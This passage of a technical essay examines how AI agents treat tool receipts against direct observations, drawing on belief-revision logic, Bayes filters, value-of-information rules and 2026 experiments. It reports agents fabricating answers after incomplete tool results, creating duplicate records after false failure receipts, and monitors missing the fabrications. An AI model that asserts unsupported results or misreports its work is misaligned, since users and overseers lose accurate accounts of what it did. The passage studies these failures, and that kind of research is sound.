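How often a model repeats the request helps show whether it relies on the receipt or checks the database. If it relied only on the receipt, it would repeat the request equally often whether or not the database had changed. The receipt would make no difference to how often it repeated the request if it relied only on checking.

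| Model | Success receipt, change absent | Success receipt, change present | Failure receipt, change absent | Failure receipt, change present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.8% | 16.2% | 46.2% | 16.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.6% | 4.6% | 90.8% | 53.1% |

GPT-5.5 appears to check the database, since the receipt made no detectable difference to how often it repeated the request. Claude Sonnet 5 responded to both the receipt and the database. Yet a false success receipt reduced GPT-5.5's task success by 26.2 points, compared with 7.7 for Claude Sonnet 5, so the receipt must have affected GPT-5.5 in some way that the repeat rate doesn't measure. Claude Sonnet 5 also completed far fewer tasks overall, so its success rate had less room to fall.

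Repeating a request that had already worked could also do damage. In 40 of the 65 tasks, the original change added a row to the database. When the row had been added but the receipt reported failure, Claude Sonnet 5 added an identical row in 51% of its runs, compared with 4% when the receipt correctly reported success. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 19% and 11%, and that difference could be due to chance. In a real application, a duplicate row might be a second payment or a second copy of an email.

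### How far the results go

The main limitation of the AppWorld experiment is that the two receipts differ in content as well as truth. The failure receipt is "The operation did not take effect; no application data was changed", whereas the success receipt is whatever the application normally returns, sometimes with an identifier for the new item. A model told explicitly that nothing changed has good reason to repeat the request, so the wording may account for many of the duplicates. The wording can't explain the whole pattern, because each receipt had the same wording whether or not the change was in the database. But a vaguer failure message might well have done less harm, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

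AgentCE-Bench has a similar problem. The truthful note arrives as a message from the user and implies that work remains, while the falsified entry appears as the agent's own completed action. The difference in scores could therefore come from the apparent speaker or the work that seems to remain, rather than from whether the record is true. To separate these explanations, Pakhomov and colleagues would add a false note from the user and a truthful correction within the agent's own action.

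The step limit on AgentCE-Bench is less of a concern, although the models used all 24 steps in 71% of runs, and more often with the falsified record than with the truthful note. The gap between the two edits was already 26 points after six steps, when over 92% of the runs with each record were still going, and it later narrowed to 22 points.

When the researchers varied both the record and the world on AgentCE-Bench, as they had on AppWorld, the effect was much weaker. Correcting the value in the grid helped 3.9 points more with the falsified record than with the original one (95% interval 0.6 to 7.2), and only Claude Sonnet 5 individually showed a clear effect. The strong dependence seen on AppWorld may therefore not carry over to other tasks. Most of the models were also continuing a run that another model had started, and newer models have since overtaken the two used in the main experiments.

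Pakhomov and colleagues chose which states to edit, so their experiments don't measure how often an agent's record is false in ordinary use. The runs that supplied the AgentCE-Bench states give some indication. The agent declared the task done in 1,074 of them, and in 393 of those (37%) the grid held a wrong value that a receipt had confirmed as entered. The receipts accurately confirmed that the tool had stored what the agent sent, but they couldn't show that the agent had chosen the wrong value. On AppWorld, all 72 successful changes in the original runs had really taken effect, so the researchers had to create the false receipts themselves.

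The results are good evidence that receipts influence these models even when they can inspect the world. They don't show whether the models inspect it before acting, because Pakhomov and colleagues counted repeated requests and duplicate rows, not how often a model looked at the database. A model that avoided a duplicate may have checked on purpose or found the existing row while doing something else. It is also unclear whether a model that finds the row concludes that the receipt was false, as Delgrande and Levesque's agent would, or continues without drawing that conclusion. This would matter later in the task, when the model has to decide whether to trust the next receipt from the same tool.

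## Degrees of belief about actions and observations

Suppose a tool reports that it has created the Archive folder, but a directory listing then shows no such folder. Hunter and Delgrande's agent settles conflicts like this by comparing ranks. But a designer has to choose the ranks, and it is hard to justify a particular number, such as 20 for a wrong listing. A designer using probabilities can estimate them by running a command a thousand times and counting the failures.

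Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque added probabilities to Scherl and Levesque's theory in *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*. To show why, they imagine a sensor that is never off by more than 2 units and gives several readings between 2.8 and 3.1. Without probabilities, the agent knows only that the true value lies between 1.1 and 4.8, and a hundred more readings of 3 would not narrow that range. But so many readings near 3 should make the agent more confident that the value is close to 3, even if the sensor is cheap.

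### Weights and nature's choices

In this theory, an agent in situation s gives each situation s′ a weight p(s′, s), which is 0 if s′ is not accessible. Its degree of belief in φ is the weight of the situations in which φ holds, divided by the total weight:

Bel(φ, s) = Σ p(s′, s) over all s′ where φ(s′) holds / Σ p(s′, s) over all s′

Bel is now a number between 0 and 1, whereas in Shapiro and colleagues' theory an agent either believes φ or doesn't.

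An effector is a part of the agent that changes the world, such as a robot's motor. The effects of a noisy effector vary, and nature chooses the outcome, as in Claßen and Delgrande's account. The function ℓ(a, s) gives the probability that action a occurs, out of the actions the agent can't tell apart. In the folder example, the agent issues the create command, and the result is either create(works) or create(fails). If the command works 95% of the time, their likelihoods are 0.95 and 0.05.

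The likelihoods can depend on the situation. In one example, the robot's movements have a standard deviation of 0.5 units on an ordinary floor and 2.4 on a slippery one. Similarly, a designer could make create(works) likely with permission and impossible without it.

One axiom gives the weights after any action. Suppose the agent is in s and nature chooses a. Take any situation s∗ that was accessible from s, and any action a∗ that the agent can't distinguish from a. If a∗ was possible in s∗, then:

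p(do(a∗, s∗), do(a, s)) = p(s∗, s) × ℓ(a∗, s∗)

All other situations get weight 0. Since the axiom still refers to what is possible, a designer has to make create(fails) possible in every situation. Otherwise the agent may again conclude that a precondition held just because it tried the action.

An agent with a noisy sensor sees the reading but does not choose it. Listing the disk can turn out to be either of two actions, list(present) or list(absent), and the agent can tell which one occurred. If listings miss an existing folder 2% of the time, list(absent) has a likelihood of 0.02 in every situation where the folder exists.

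Ordinary sensing is the special case in which the sensor never errs, so the correct report has likelihood 1 and any other report has likelihood 0. Every situation that disagrees with the report gets weight 0, and the others keep their weights. This leaves the agent with the same situations as the axiom for B does. Bacchus and colleagues apply this to Moore's safe. In their model, the agent can read a number off the piece of paper only if that number is the combination, so after reading it the agent knows the combination.

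The axiom only multiplies weights, so a weight of 0 stays 0. An agent that starts out certain of something false therefore cannot correct that belief, just as it could not under the axiom for B.

### The Bayes filter

Control theorists arrived at the same calculation separately. In 1965 Karl Johan Åström described the general problem of controlling a system whose state the controller can't observe directly. Researchers now call this model a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by six components:

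- S, a set of states.
- A, a set of actions.
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′.
- R(s, a), the reward for doing a in s.
- Ω, a set of possible observations.
- O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o after action a has led to s′.

Here s is a state, not a history of actions. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action. Like Levesque's version of the axiom for B, the model doesn't separate physical actions from sensing actions.

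The agent's belief state b gives each state a probability. After the agent does a and observes o, the Bayes filter computes the new belief state b′ in two steps:

1. Prediction: b̄(s′) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × b(s), summed over all states s.
2. Correction: b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × b̄(s′) / Pr(o | a, b).

In the prediction step, the agent distributes each state's probability among the states that state can turn into. In the correction step, it multiplies each state's probability by the likelihood of the observation in that state, then divides by Pr(o | a, b), the overall probability of the observation, so that the results add up to 1. Prediction corresponds to update, which also works state by state, and correction corresponds to revision by information that is compatible with what the agent believes.

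Bacchus and colleagues derive both steps from their axiom. If all the errors follow normal distributions, the result is the Kalman filter, a standard method in engineering. The agent then needs to keep only a mean and a variance. Each movement increases the variance, and each reading reduces it.

### The folder example in numbers

Suppose the agent knows there is no Archive folder and issues a command to create one, which works with probability 0.95. The tool then prints "success", which it does with probability 0.99 if the command worked and 0.5 if it failed. The agent lists the disk twice, and neither listing shows Archive. A listing omits the folder with probability 0.02 if it exists and 0.98 if it doesn't.

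| Step | Weight with a folder | Weight without a folder | Probability that the folder exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create command | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| "Success" receipt | 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9405 | 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 | 0.974 |
| First listing without Archive | 0.9405 × 0.02 = 0.0188 | 0.025 × 0.98 = 0.0245 | 0.43 |
| Second listing without Archive | 0.0188 × 0.02 = 0.0004 | 0.0245 × 0.98 = 0.0240 | 0.015 |

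The receipt changes the agent's belief only a little, because it is only about twice as likely after a success as after a failure. Each listing is 49 times as likely if the folder doesn't exist as if it does, but one listing isn't enough to settle whether it exists, because the agent had good reason to expect it.

The filter can also estimate why the folder is missing if the states include the possible causes. Suppose 0.04 of the 0.05 chance of failure comes from a lack of permission and 0.01 from unknown faults. After the second listing, the agent assigns a probability of about 0.79 to a lack of permission and about 0.20 to an unknown fault.

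The agent has to update its beliefs on the fact that it received a message, which is different from assuming that the message is true. Bacchus and colleagues give the example of a room that may contain a book and may have its light on, with all four combinations equally likely. A sensor can detect the book only if the light is on. If the agent learned only that there is a book, the probability that the light is on would stay at 1/2, but if the sensor detects the book, the light must be on. An agent that treats the message "success" as proof that the folder exists makes a similar mistake. It sets the probability that the folder exists to 1, so no later listing can lower it.

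### Why the agent has to predict first

Before the create command, the agent assigns a probability of 0 to the folder existing. If it skips the prediction step and updates directly on the receipt, it multiplies 0 by 0.99 and gets 0. The probability will stay at 0 however many listings show the folder.

In a longer example from Bacchus and colleagues, a robot on a line assigns probability 1/2 to being at position 10 and 1/8 to each of positions 8, 9, 11 and 12. Its sensor gives the right position half the time, a reading one too high a quarter of the time, and a reading one too low a quarter of the time. The robot reads 11 twice, moves back exactly 2 units, and reads 9.

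| Position | After two readings of 11 | After moving back 2 | After a reading of 9 | After a reading of 9, without prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 4/9 | 4/13 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 4/9 | 8/13 | 0 |
| 10 | 4/9 | 1/9 | 1/13 | 1 |
| 11 | 4/9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 1/9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that skips the prediction step still believes it is at 10, 11 or 12 when it reads 9. Only position 10 could produce that reading, so the robot becomes certain it is at 10, although the correct probability is 1/13.

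Noisy movements also spread out the robot's beliefs. The robot next moves forward exactly 2 units, which makes 11 the most likely position, with probability 8/13 (62%). It then tries to move one unit forward and one unit back, and each movement can be off by one. The probability of position 11 falls to 33%, and another reading of 11 raises it to 58%. If the robot ignored these errors when predicting its position, it would still assign 62% to position 11 after the two movements, which would be overconfident.

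### When the distribution is enough

The belief state is a sufficient statistic for the agent's history. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that once the agent has computed it properly, further details of past actions and observations add no information about the current state. An agent could therefore delete its whole record of them and lose no information about which folders exist now.

An agent needs to store more than the most probable state. If it stored only "the folder exists", it would treat a probability of 0.974 the same as one of 0.51, even though a single listing without Archive would affect the two very differently.

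Sufficiency also requires a correct model whose states include everything that affects later outcomes and observations. The second listing in the example lowered the probability to 0.015 because its errors were independent of the first listing's. If both came from the same cache, the second would only repeat the first, and the probability should stay at 0.43. To model this correctly, a designer has to include the cache's contents in the state. Similarly, if a create command prints "success" only when it has made a new folder, the state has to include whether the folder is new, because O depends on the state after the action.

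*On the Verification of Belief Programs* (Liu and Lakemeyer, 2022) allows the agent's model to be wrong. In one example, a robot is looking for coffee, which is at position 2. Its sensor detects the coffee with probability 0.8 at position 2 and gives a false alarm with probability 0.1 at positions 1 and 3, but the robot believes the sensor is perfect. If the robot is at position 1, thinks it might be at position 2, and gets a false alarm, it becomes certain that it has found the coffee. The results of a Bayes filter are therefore only as accurate as the error rates it is given.

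The summary also covers only the present, so an agent that keeps just the probability of the folder can't later work out which of its commands failed, as with merged possibilities.

### Probabilities and plausibility rankings

A plausibility ranking needs the same kinds of input as a Bayes filter, but in a coarser form. The designer ranks the initial states, the outcomes of each action and the errors of each sensor. Suppose that a failed command has rank 1, as does a listing that omits an existing folder. A "success" message after a failure has rank 0, since it happens half the time. Adding up the ranks gives a similar result to the filter:

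| Evidence so far | Probability of a folder | Rank with a folder | Rank without a folder | Belief from the ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create command | 0.95 | 0 | 1 | Folder |
| "Success" receipt | 0.974 | 0 | 1 | Folder |
| One listing without Archive | 0.43 | 1 | 1 | None |
| Two listings without Archive | 0.015 | 2 | 1 | No folder |

The ranks work here because each stands roughly for an order of magnitude of probability. *Qualitative MDPs and POMDPs* (Bonet and Pearl, 2013) treats rank k as a probability of about εᵏ, where ε is a small unknown number. Multiplying probabilities then corresponds to adding ranks, but adding probabilities corresponds to taking the lowest rank, so many small risks never add up to a large one. If an agent creates 14 folders and each command fails independently with probability 0.05, the probability that at least one folder is missing is 51%. In a ranking,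 "at least one is missing" has rank 1, the same rank as a particular folder being missing, so the agent believes that all 14 exist.

This makes rankings a poor basis for comparing plans, so Bonet and Pearl convert them into expressions in ε before planning. If a command's success has rank 0 and its failure has rank 1, success gets probability 1 − ε and failure gets ε. The chance of at least one failure in 14 commands is about 14ε, so a planner can rate 14 commands as riskier than one even when the value of ε is unknown.

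Rankings can also handle noisy sensors badly, since a single false reading can make Shapiro and colleagues' agent discard the true situation. In *Belief change with noisy sensing in the situation calculus*, Ma, Liu and Miller (2012) instead have the agent treat situations that conflict with a reading as less plausible, as Delgrande and Levesque do.

Ma and colleagues prove that if false readings are rare and some sequence of checks would identify the actual situation, an agent that keeps repeating those checks will have correct beliefs almost all the time. However, the agent always believes its latest reading. After two listings without the Archive folder and then one with it, the agent would believe the folder exists, whereas a Bayes filter would return to a probability of 0.43.

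Bonet and Pearl point out that designers often know the structure of a problem but have only rough estimates of the numbers, and that filling in the rest is often arbitrary. For a command-line tool, some of the numbers are easy to measure, but others take more work. For example, if a command fails 5% of the time, a thousand test runs give only about 50 failures from which to estimate how often a failed run wrongly prints "success".

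A designer who is unsure of a probability can try several values. In the folder example, suppose the command works with a probability between 0.9 and 0.99. After one listing without Archive, the probability that the folder exists is between 0.27 and 0.80, so the answer depends heavily on which value is right. After two such listings, it is between 0.007 and 0.075, so the agent can be fairly sure across the whole range that there is no folder. Trying several values seems better than using a ranking if the designer can at least give a range, but a ranking makes more sense if the designer knows only which failures are more surprising than others.

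### What logic adds

The usual probabilistic methods require the designer to specify a lot of detail. Belle notes in a 2020 survey that a Kalman filter needs a complete prior distribution, and that a Bayesian network, which represents how variables depend on one another, needs a list of which variables are independent. In Bacchus and colleagues' theory, the designer can instead use logical constraints to state whatever is known. Many distributions may satisfy these constraints, and the agent's conclusions are then only as specific as the constraints allow.

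Belle (2023), in *Statistical relational learning and neuro-symbolic AI*, gives the example of knowing only that Alice or Carol smokes. The probabilities that each of them smokes can't both be 0, but nothing else follows about either one. Most languages that combine probabilities with relations between objects either don't allow such a statement or add assumptions to determine a single distribution. They also usually fix the list of objects in advance. In first-order logic, one can state that no smoker has green eyes without saying who the smokers are or how many there are. An agent on someone else's computer often has this kind of partial knowledge. For example, it may know that every file in a folder is a backup without knowing how many files there are.

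Logic also describes actions more compactly. Kaelbling and colleagues acknowledge that their methods have to list every state. Ten fluents give 1,024 states, so a full table of T has over a million entries for each action. Ten successor state axioms can contain the same information when the effects are certain, and a few likelihoods can cover the ways each action may fail.

Logic alone can represent that either the receipt or the listing is wrong, but not which is more likely to be wrong. Nor can it compare how much the agent stands to lose. If the agent moves three files and there is no folder, it loses two of them. The expected loss is about 0.05 files after the receipt and 1.1 files after the first listing. A set of possible states contains both outcomes in each case, so it gives the agent no reason to be more careful after the listing.

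Combining the two is therefore attractive, but it makes the computation harder. Liu and Lakemeyer represent an agent's beliefs as a set of probability distributions, so that information about the probabilities themselves can be incomplete. They ask whether a program can check in advance that the coffee robot will eventually be certain that it has reached the coffee. They show that no algorithm can answer such questions in general, but they find a restricted case in which one can.

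Belle also says it is unclear how to compute beliefs efficiently when the theory leaves the distribution open. With a single known distribution, an agent can approximate its beliefs using a particle filter, which draws sample situations from the agent's initial beliefs, applies the successor state axioms to each one, and weights the samples by how well they fit the readings. The degree of belief in φ is the share of the total weight on samples where φ holds. Belle describes a programming language that works this way. A designer writes instructions such as "move" and "read the sonar", and the language keeps track of the errors.

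## When an agent should look before it acts

A Bayes filter computes what an agent should believe after an observation, but not whether the agent should make the observation. The agent has to observe first when it lacks information that an action requires. Moore (1985), in *A Formal Theory Of Knowledge and Action*, separates a plan's physical prerequisites from the information needed to carry it out. In Moore's example of opening a safe, the agent must meet the physical prerequisite of standing in front of the safe and the knowledge precondition of knowing its combination.

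An agent can issue a move command without knowing whether the destination exists, so the command itself has no knowledge precondition. However, a rule about when to use the command can create one. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* proposes the principle that if a condition is necessary for an action, then knowing that the condition holds is also necessary. Suppose an agent must not move files unless the Archive folder exists. If it moves them without knowing that the folder exists, it would also move them in some situation that it can't distinguish from the actual one but where the folder is missing, which would break the rule. So the agent can be sure of following the rule only if it knows that the folder exists, either from a reliable receipt or from looking.

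### Plans that are correct but can't be carried out

An agent can have a plan that is certain to succeed and still be unable to follow it. *Ability and Knowing How in the Situation Calculus* (Lespérance, Levesque and colleagues, 2000) gives the example of an agent that knows there is a treasure behind one of two doors and a monster behind the other, but not which is which. The plan "if the treasure is behind door 1, go through door 1, otherwise go through door 2" always leads to the treasure. As with Son and Baral's locked door, the agent can't follow the plan until it finds out which branch applies, for instance by looking through a window in one of the doors.

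Lespérance and colleagues define ability with an action selection function f, which assigns an action to every situation. By following f from s, the agent can get to a goal φ if f leads to some situation s′ that meets two conditions:

- Knows(φ, s′): when the agent arrives, it knows that the goal holds.
- ∃a Knows(f(now) = a, s∗) for every situation s∗ on the way: at each step, the agent knows which action f prescribes. "Now" stands for whichever situation the agent might be in.

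"Go through the door with the treasure" fails the second condition, since the agent doesn't know which door that is. The agent can achieve φ if it knows of some f that will get it there:

Can(φ, s) ≡ ∃f Knows(CanGet(φ, f, now), s)

The definition also covers plans of unknown length. Suppose an agent has to cut down a tree and knows that some finite number of chops will fell it, but not how many. It can achieve the goal by chopping and checking in turn. Without a way to check, it can't achieve the goal, because it will never know that the tree is down.

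Levesque had earlier made knowledge part of what counts as a plan. On his definition, a plan is a program that the robot knows at the outset will lead to a situation where the goal holds. Belle (2018), in *On Plans With Loops and Noise*, restates the condition, which has to follow from the axioms, roughly as:

∀s [B(s, S₀) → ∃s′ (T*(start, s, end, s′) ∧ φ(s′))]

T*(start, s, end, s′) means that running the whole program in situation s leads to situation s′. The program must reach the goal from every situation the robot initially considers possible. Levesque's programs can branch only on the result of a sensing action the robot has just done, so the robot always knows which branch to take.

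By this standard, "create the folder, list the disk, and move the files if Archive is there" is not a correct plan for getting the files into Archive, because the agent may lack permission to create it. The plan is correct for the weaker goal of moving the files if the agent has permission or the folder already exists, and leaving them where they are otherwise. Without the listing, it isn't correct for either goal.

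A programmer doesn't have to write every check by hand. In *How to Execute a Conditional?*, Scherl, Lespérance and colleagues propose that the software running a Golog program should plan how to find out whether a condition holds just before the program tests it. In their example, a robot makes a three-egg omelette from eggs that may be bad. The program only tells the robot to throw out the small bowl if the egg in it is bad. The software adds an inspection if the light is good enough, or a sniff if the robot doesn't have a cold. A harness could similarly list the disk's contents before any step that depends on a folder.

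Levesque's definition requires a plan to be guaranteed to work, so a plan that fails in even one possible situation is incorrect, whether the chance of that situation is one in two or one in a million. Noisy sensors make guarantees even harder to get. Belle quotes Levesque's remark that it "remains to be seen" how to extend his account to noisy sensors, and sets out to do so using Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque's degrees of belief. But an agent that can't be certain also has to decide how much checking is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be.

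### The value of a check

Ronald Howard set out the standard way to make this decision in 1966. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026), in *Before Agents Decide*, write his rule as choosing the action e that maximises:

E[V(I_e) | I, e] − c(e)

I is the agent's current evidence, I_e is its evidence after action e, and c(e) is the cost of e. V is the expected value of the decision the agent makes with the evidence it has. One option for e is to gather nothing and decide now, in which case c(e) = 0 and I_e = I.

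In the Bayes filter example, the agent still assigned a 2.6% probability to a silent failure after receiving the "success" message. Suppose that a perfect check reduces the agent's utility by 1, and that if the agent finds the folder missing, it can avoid the loss with no further reduction.

| Option | Expected cost if a failure costs 200 | Expected cost if a failure costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Move the files now | 0.026 × 200 = 5.2 | 0.026 × 10 = 0.26 |
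| Check first | 1 | 1 |

The agent should check only in the first case. Checking breaks even when the loss from a failure is about 38, since 1 / 0.026 ≈ 38.

The agent usually also has to do something about the missing folder. Suppose a failure has a penalty of 200, and stopping to ask the user has a penalty of 4. Without a check, asking is better than moving the files, which has an expected penalty of 5.2. With a perfect check, the agent has to ask only 2.6% of the time, so the expected penalty is about 1.10. If the check is a listing that is wrong 2% of the time in either direction, the expected penalty is about 1.28, so the check is still well worth making.

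A check is useless if no result would change what the agent does, even if the check takes little effort. In the folder example, after the first move, a check for anything named Archive succeeds whether or not there is a folder, so the agent learns nothing from it.

The rule also relies on the agent's own probabilities. If an agent is certain that the folder exists, as Gemini CLI seemed to be, the expected loss from moving the files is 0 and no check seems worth making. Delgrande and Levesque's agent has a similar problem, because it always expects a check to confirm what it believes. An overconfident agent therefore won't check if it decides by the value of information alone. A designer could require a check before any action that is hard to undo, or have the agent assume a minimum probability of failure for each tool.

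### Acting in order to find out

In 1994 the cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio distinguished epistemic actions, which uncover information or make it easier to use, from pragmatic actions, which directly advance a task. Liu and colleagues give the example of a Rubik's Cube, where turning one face is a pragmatic action because it changes the puzzle, and turning the whole cube is an epistemic action because it only shows the player another side.

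In October 2026 they proposed applying the distinction to language model agents, which they think should judge whether their evidence is good enough before acting on it. They describe three ways to improve that evidence. An agent can acquire missing evidence, for example by asking the user a question. It can transform evidence it already has, for example by sorting a list or drawing a diagram. Or it can probe, which means changing something to see what happens, as when an agent in the simulated laboratory ScienceWorld builds a circuit to test whether a material conducts electricity.

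Only some of these are sensing actions in the logicians' sense. Building a circuit and issuing a create command to check for permission both change the world. Sorting a list reveals nothing new to a logically omniscient agent, which already knows everything that follows from its evidence, but it can still help a language model, which may overlook evidence it already has. Liu and colleagues account for this by making V depend on the agent, so that rearranging evidence can be worthwhile for one agent and not for another.

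They also argue that the rule can only rank the actions an agent has. An agent whose tools only let it search can't run an experiment, even if it knows exactly how much the result would be worth. Since the same tool call can serve either purpose, they want logs to record what the agent was trying to decide and what it expected to learn. The proposal includes no experiments, but it outlines a test. Researchers would give some agents the epistemic action they need, and make the same action available to others without telling them when to use it. The gap between the two groups would show how often agents fail to recognise that they need more evidence.

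### Agents with faulty tools

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, come close to testing this by making tools fail on purpose. They gave agents 30 multi-step tasks with real files, databases, a local web server and a restricted shell. In each run they targeted one tool call with one of nine faults, such as a permission error, a timeout or a result missing some of its data. Every task had another way to reach the answer. They graded the final answer as correct, fabricated (asserting wrong or unsupported values) or an honest failure (reporting that the data was unavailable, or giving no result). The table covers 2,100 runs, 525 for each model.

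| Model | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |

The most harmful fault was a result that looked complete but wasn't, which led to fabrication in 38.3% of runs. For example, an agent that received only half the rows of a table could report total revenue of $32,000 when the correct figure was $48,750. After permission errors, by contrast, agents fabricated in 15.3% of runs and failed honestly in 78.1%. The 38.3% figure is probably an underestimate, because the fault didn't change the output in 84 of the 307 runs where it was triggered.

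Kaynar and colleagues also kept the task and the faulty call the same and varied only what the call returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after a misleading partial result and in 16.0% after an explicit denial. This is good evidence that the content of the result affects how often agents fabricate, and that the difference isn't only due to which tasks have which faults.

The theory of sensing suggests why. A permission error rules out success, because a call that worked would not have returned one. Half a table looks just like a complete result from a smaller table, so only an agent that already considers missing rows possible would doubt it. Most agents in the study seemed not to consider this. In 554 of the 609 runs where a call returned incomplete or corrupted data, the agent repeated the call at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. Kaynar and colleagues call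 this "silent ingestion". Repeating the call might not have helped, because these faults were permanent. A different check, such as counting the rows, would have been more useful.

The paper concludes that the type of fault matters more than the model. Fault type explains 1.6 times as much of the variation in fabrication, but the shares are only about 6% for fault type and 4% for the model, so neither helps much to predict what will happen in a particular run. The four models tested are also much less capable than the best current ones, which may fabricate less often.

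Several changes to the agents affected how often they fabricated:

- Removing their written reasoning raised fabrication from 17.3% to 25.6%, and left the share of correct answers almost unchanged.
- Telling them never to invent data lowered it to 13.7%, but made no improvement when data was incomplete (38% before, 40% after). An agent that hasn't noticed the missing rows doesn't think it is inventing anything.
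- Adding a monitor lowered it to 10.8% and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. The monitor combined a stronger model, which stepped in after errors, with code that compared the final answer with the tools' outputs.

The monitor also helped little with incomplete data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It activated only after an error, and in 224 of these 324 runs it never activated. Even when it did, it could miss a total computed from half a table, because that total matched the rows the agent had received.

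The reason a call failed can matter as much to an agent as the failure itself. When Kaynar and colleagues let agents change the permissions on a file the agents couldn't read, DeepSeek-V4's success rate in these cases rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 0% to 4.2%.

### Actions that succeed but report an error

A payment service may process a request but fail to answer in time. An agent that takes the timeout as a failure will then pay twice, much as Claude Sonnet 5 added duplicate rows in Pakhomov and colleagues' experiment. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, put a program between the model and its tools to prevent this. It works as follows:

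1. It sends the request with an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a server recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once.
2. If the response is a clear success or a clear failure, it passes that on to the model.
3. If the response is ambiguous, such as a timeout, it waits and then checks whether the intended effect has happened.
4. If the effect has happened, it reports success. If not, it sends the request again with the same key. If it can't tell, it goes back to waiting.

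Mansoor and colleagues tested this with a Gemini Flash-Lite agent on two simulated tasks, activating a customer's account and recording an invoice, with 25 runs for each combination of task, method and fault rate. At the highest fault rate, agents that simply retried caused duplicate effects in 72% of runs on the first task and 76% on the second. Agents with the wrapper did so in 20% of runs on both tasks. The share of customer tasks completed rose from 64% to 100%, but completion was defined by the customer's final status, so a run with duplicates could still count as complete.

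The comparison favors the wrapper because the other agents were prompted to retry without checking and to leave out the keys. It shows that checking beats a deliberately careless policy, but not how careful the model would have been without those instructions. In a separate test, agents that checked but never retried completed about 80% of tasks, compared with about 72% for the full wrapper and 58% for agents that only retried. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from checking, and a retry gives the tool another chance to go wrong.

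The wrapper also accepts every clear success message without checking it, so it would not help an agent in the folder example whose create command prints "success" but fails. By the value-of-information rule, whether to check should depend on how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do, and a success message only lowers the likelihood.

### Checks before the action

An agent's mistakes can sometimes be caught before they have any effect. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested a program that checks each shell command before it runs, looking at whether the syntax is valid, whether the tool is installed, and whether the tool accepts the options in the command. On 9,930 commands for 482 tools, the program caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. The syntax and installation checks caught half of the errors with no false alarms. All of the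 false alarms came from options that existed but that the program had failed to extract from the tool's documentation. When it gave no verdict on the most ambiguous kind of option, the false alarm rate fell to 7.0% and it caught just as many errors.

A 10% false alarm rate may be a bigger problem in practice than in the test, because a competent agent writes mostly valid commands, whereas four-fifths of the test commands were invalid. If 50 out of 1,000 commands were invalid, the program would catch about 48 of them but also flag 95 valid commands. Althoubi suggests blocking a command only when the syntax is wrong or the tool is missing, and warning about doubtful options. The errors in the test were also artificial. The only commands from a real model were 42 from an unspecified version of Claude, all of them valid, so the study doesn't show how many of a real agent's mistakes the program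 would catch.

A second experiment tested 640 edits to 224 Python files. If an agent specified an edit by line number and the file had since shifted by one line, the edit silently damaged the file 99.1% of the time. If the agent instead quoted the text to replace, and the editing program required an unambiguous match, the edit either worked or failed with an error. Looser matching made more edits succeed but also applied some in the wrong place. A version that rejected doubtful matches made one silent mistake in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51% of single edits to files that had changed, compared with 98% for the looser version.

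Neither kind of check tests whether an action is a good idea. In the folder example, the move command has valid syntax and names an installed tool, so the command checker would allow it. Althoubi suggests that a file operation could also confirm that its path exists, which would have stopped the moves.

### Slow, outdated and faulty checks

The time needed for checking varies greatly. Althoubi's command checker typically takes 2.55 milliseconds once it has read a tool's documentation, so an agent can run it before every command. Kaynar and colleagues' monitor added an average of 6.4 model calls to runs of about 11 steps. That is a lot of overhead for reading a file, but reasonable for sending a payment.

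A check can also be out of date by the time the agent acts on it. Checking more often makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. It is safer to make the condition part of the action. An edit that quotes the old text does this, because it fails if that text has changed. In the folder example, the agent could use a move command that fails unless the destination is a folder.

The opposite problem is looking too soon. Many online services take a moment to show a change everywhere, so a check straight after an action may find the old state and prompt an unnecessary retry. Mansoor and colleagues' wrapper therefore allows "unknown" as a result. They also warn that a check has to cover everything the action was meant to do. For example, a check that only looks for an invoice row would pass a row with the amount missing.

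### When a tool's output is evidence

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) object in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* that agents often treat a claim as an observation just because it came from a tool. Suppose an agent has a "risk expert" tool that sends its question to a second language model, which answers "high risk". The harness records this answer in the same form as a database result, although nobody has observed anything. Romanchuk and Bondar call this semantic laundering. A poorly supported claim appears well supported after passing through a trusted interface, even though no new observation or validated inference justifies the change.

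They divide tools into observers, such as sensors and database queries, computations, such as sorting, and generators, such as language models. They argue that only observers and computations should count as sources of observations. They also present a theorem that circular justification is inevitable if a system puts the outputs of agents and tools in one category, accepts every tool result as an observation, and lets statements from models influence what it accepts. The theorem nearly restates its assumptions, but those assumptions describe many agents. If a second model's answer counts as an observation, one model's guess can become the evidence for another's.

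Romanchuk and Bondar go further and conclude that a stronger model can't solve the problem, and that having one model judge another is unsound unless the system keeps the categories apart. This seems too strong, because a Bayes filter can treat a message from any source as evidence for a claim if the message is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. A designer can estimate those likelihoods for a model by comparing its past verdicts with the facts.

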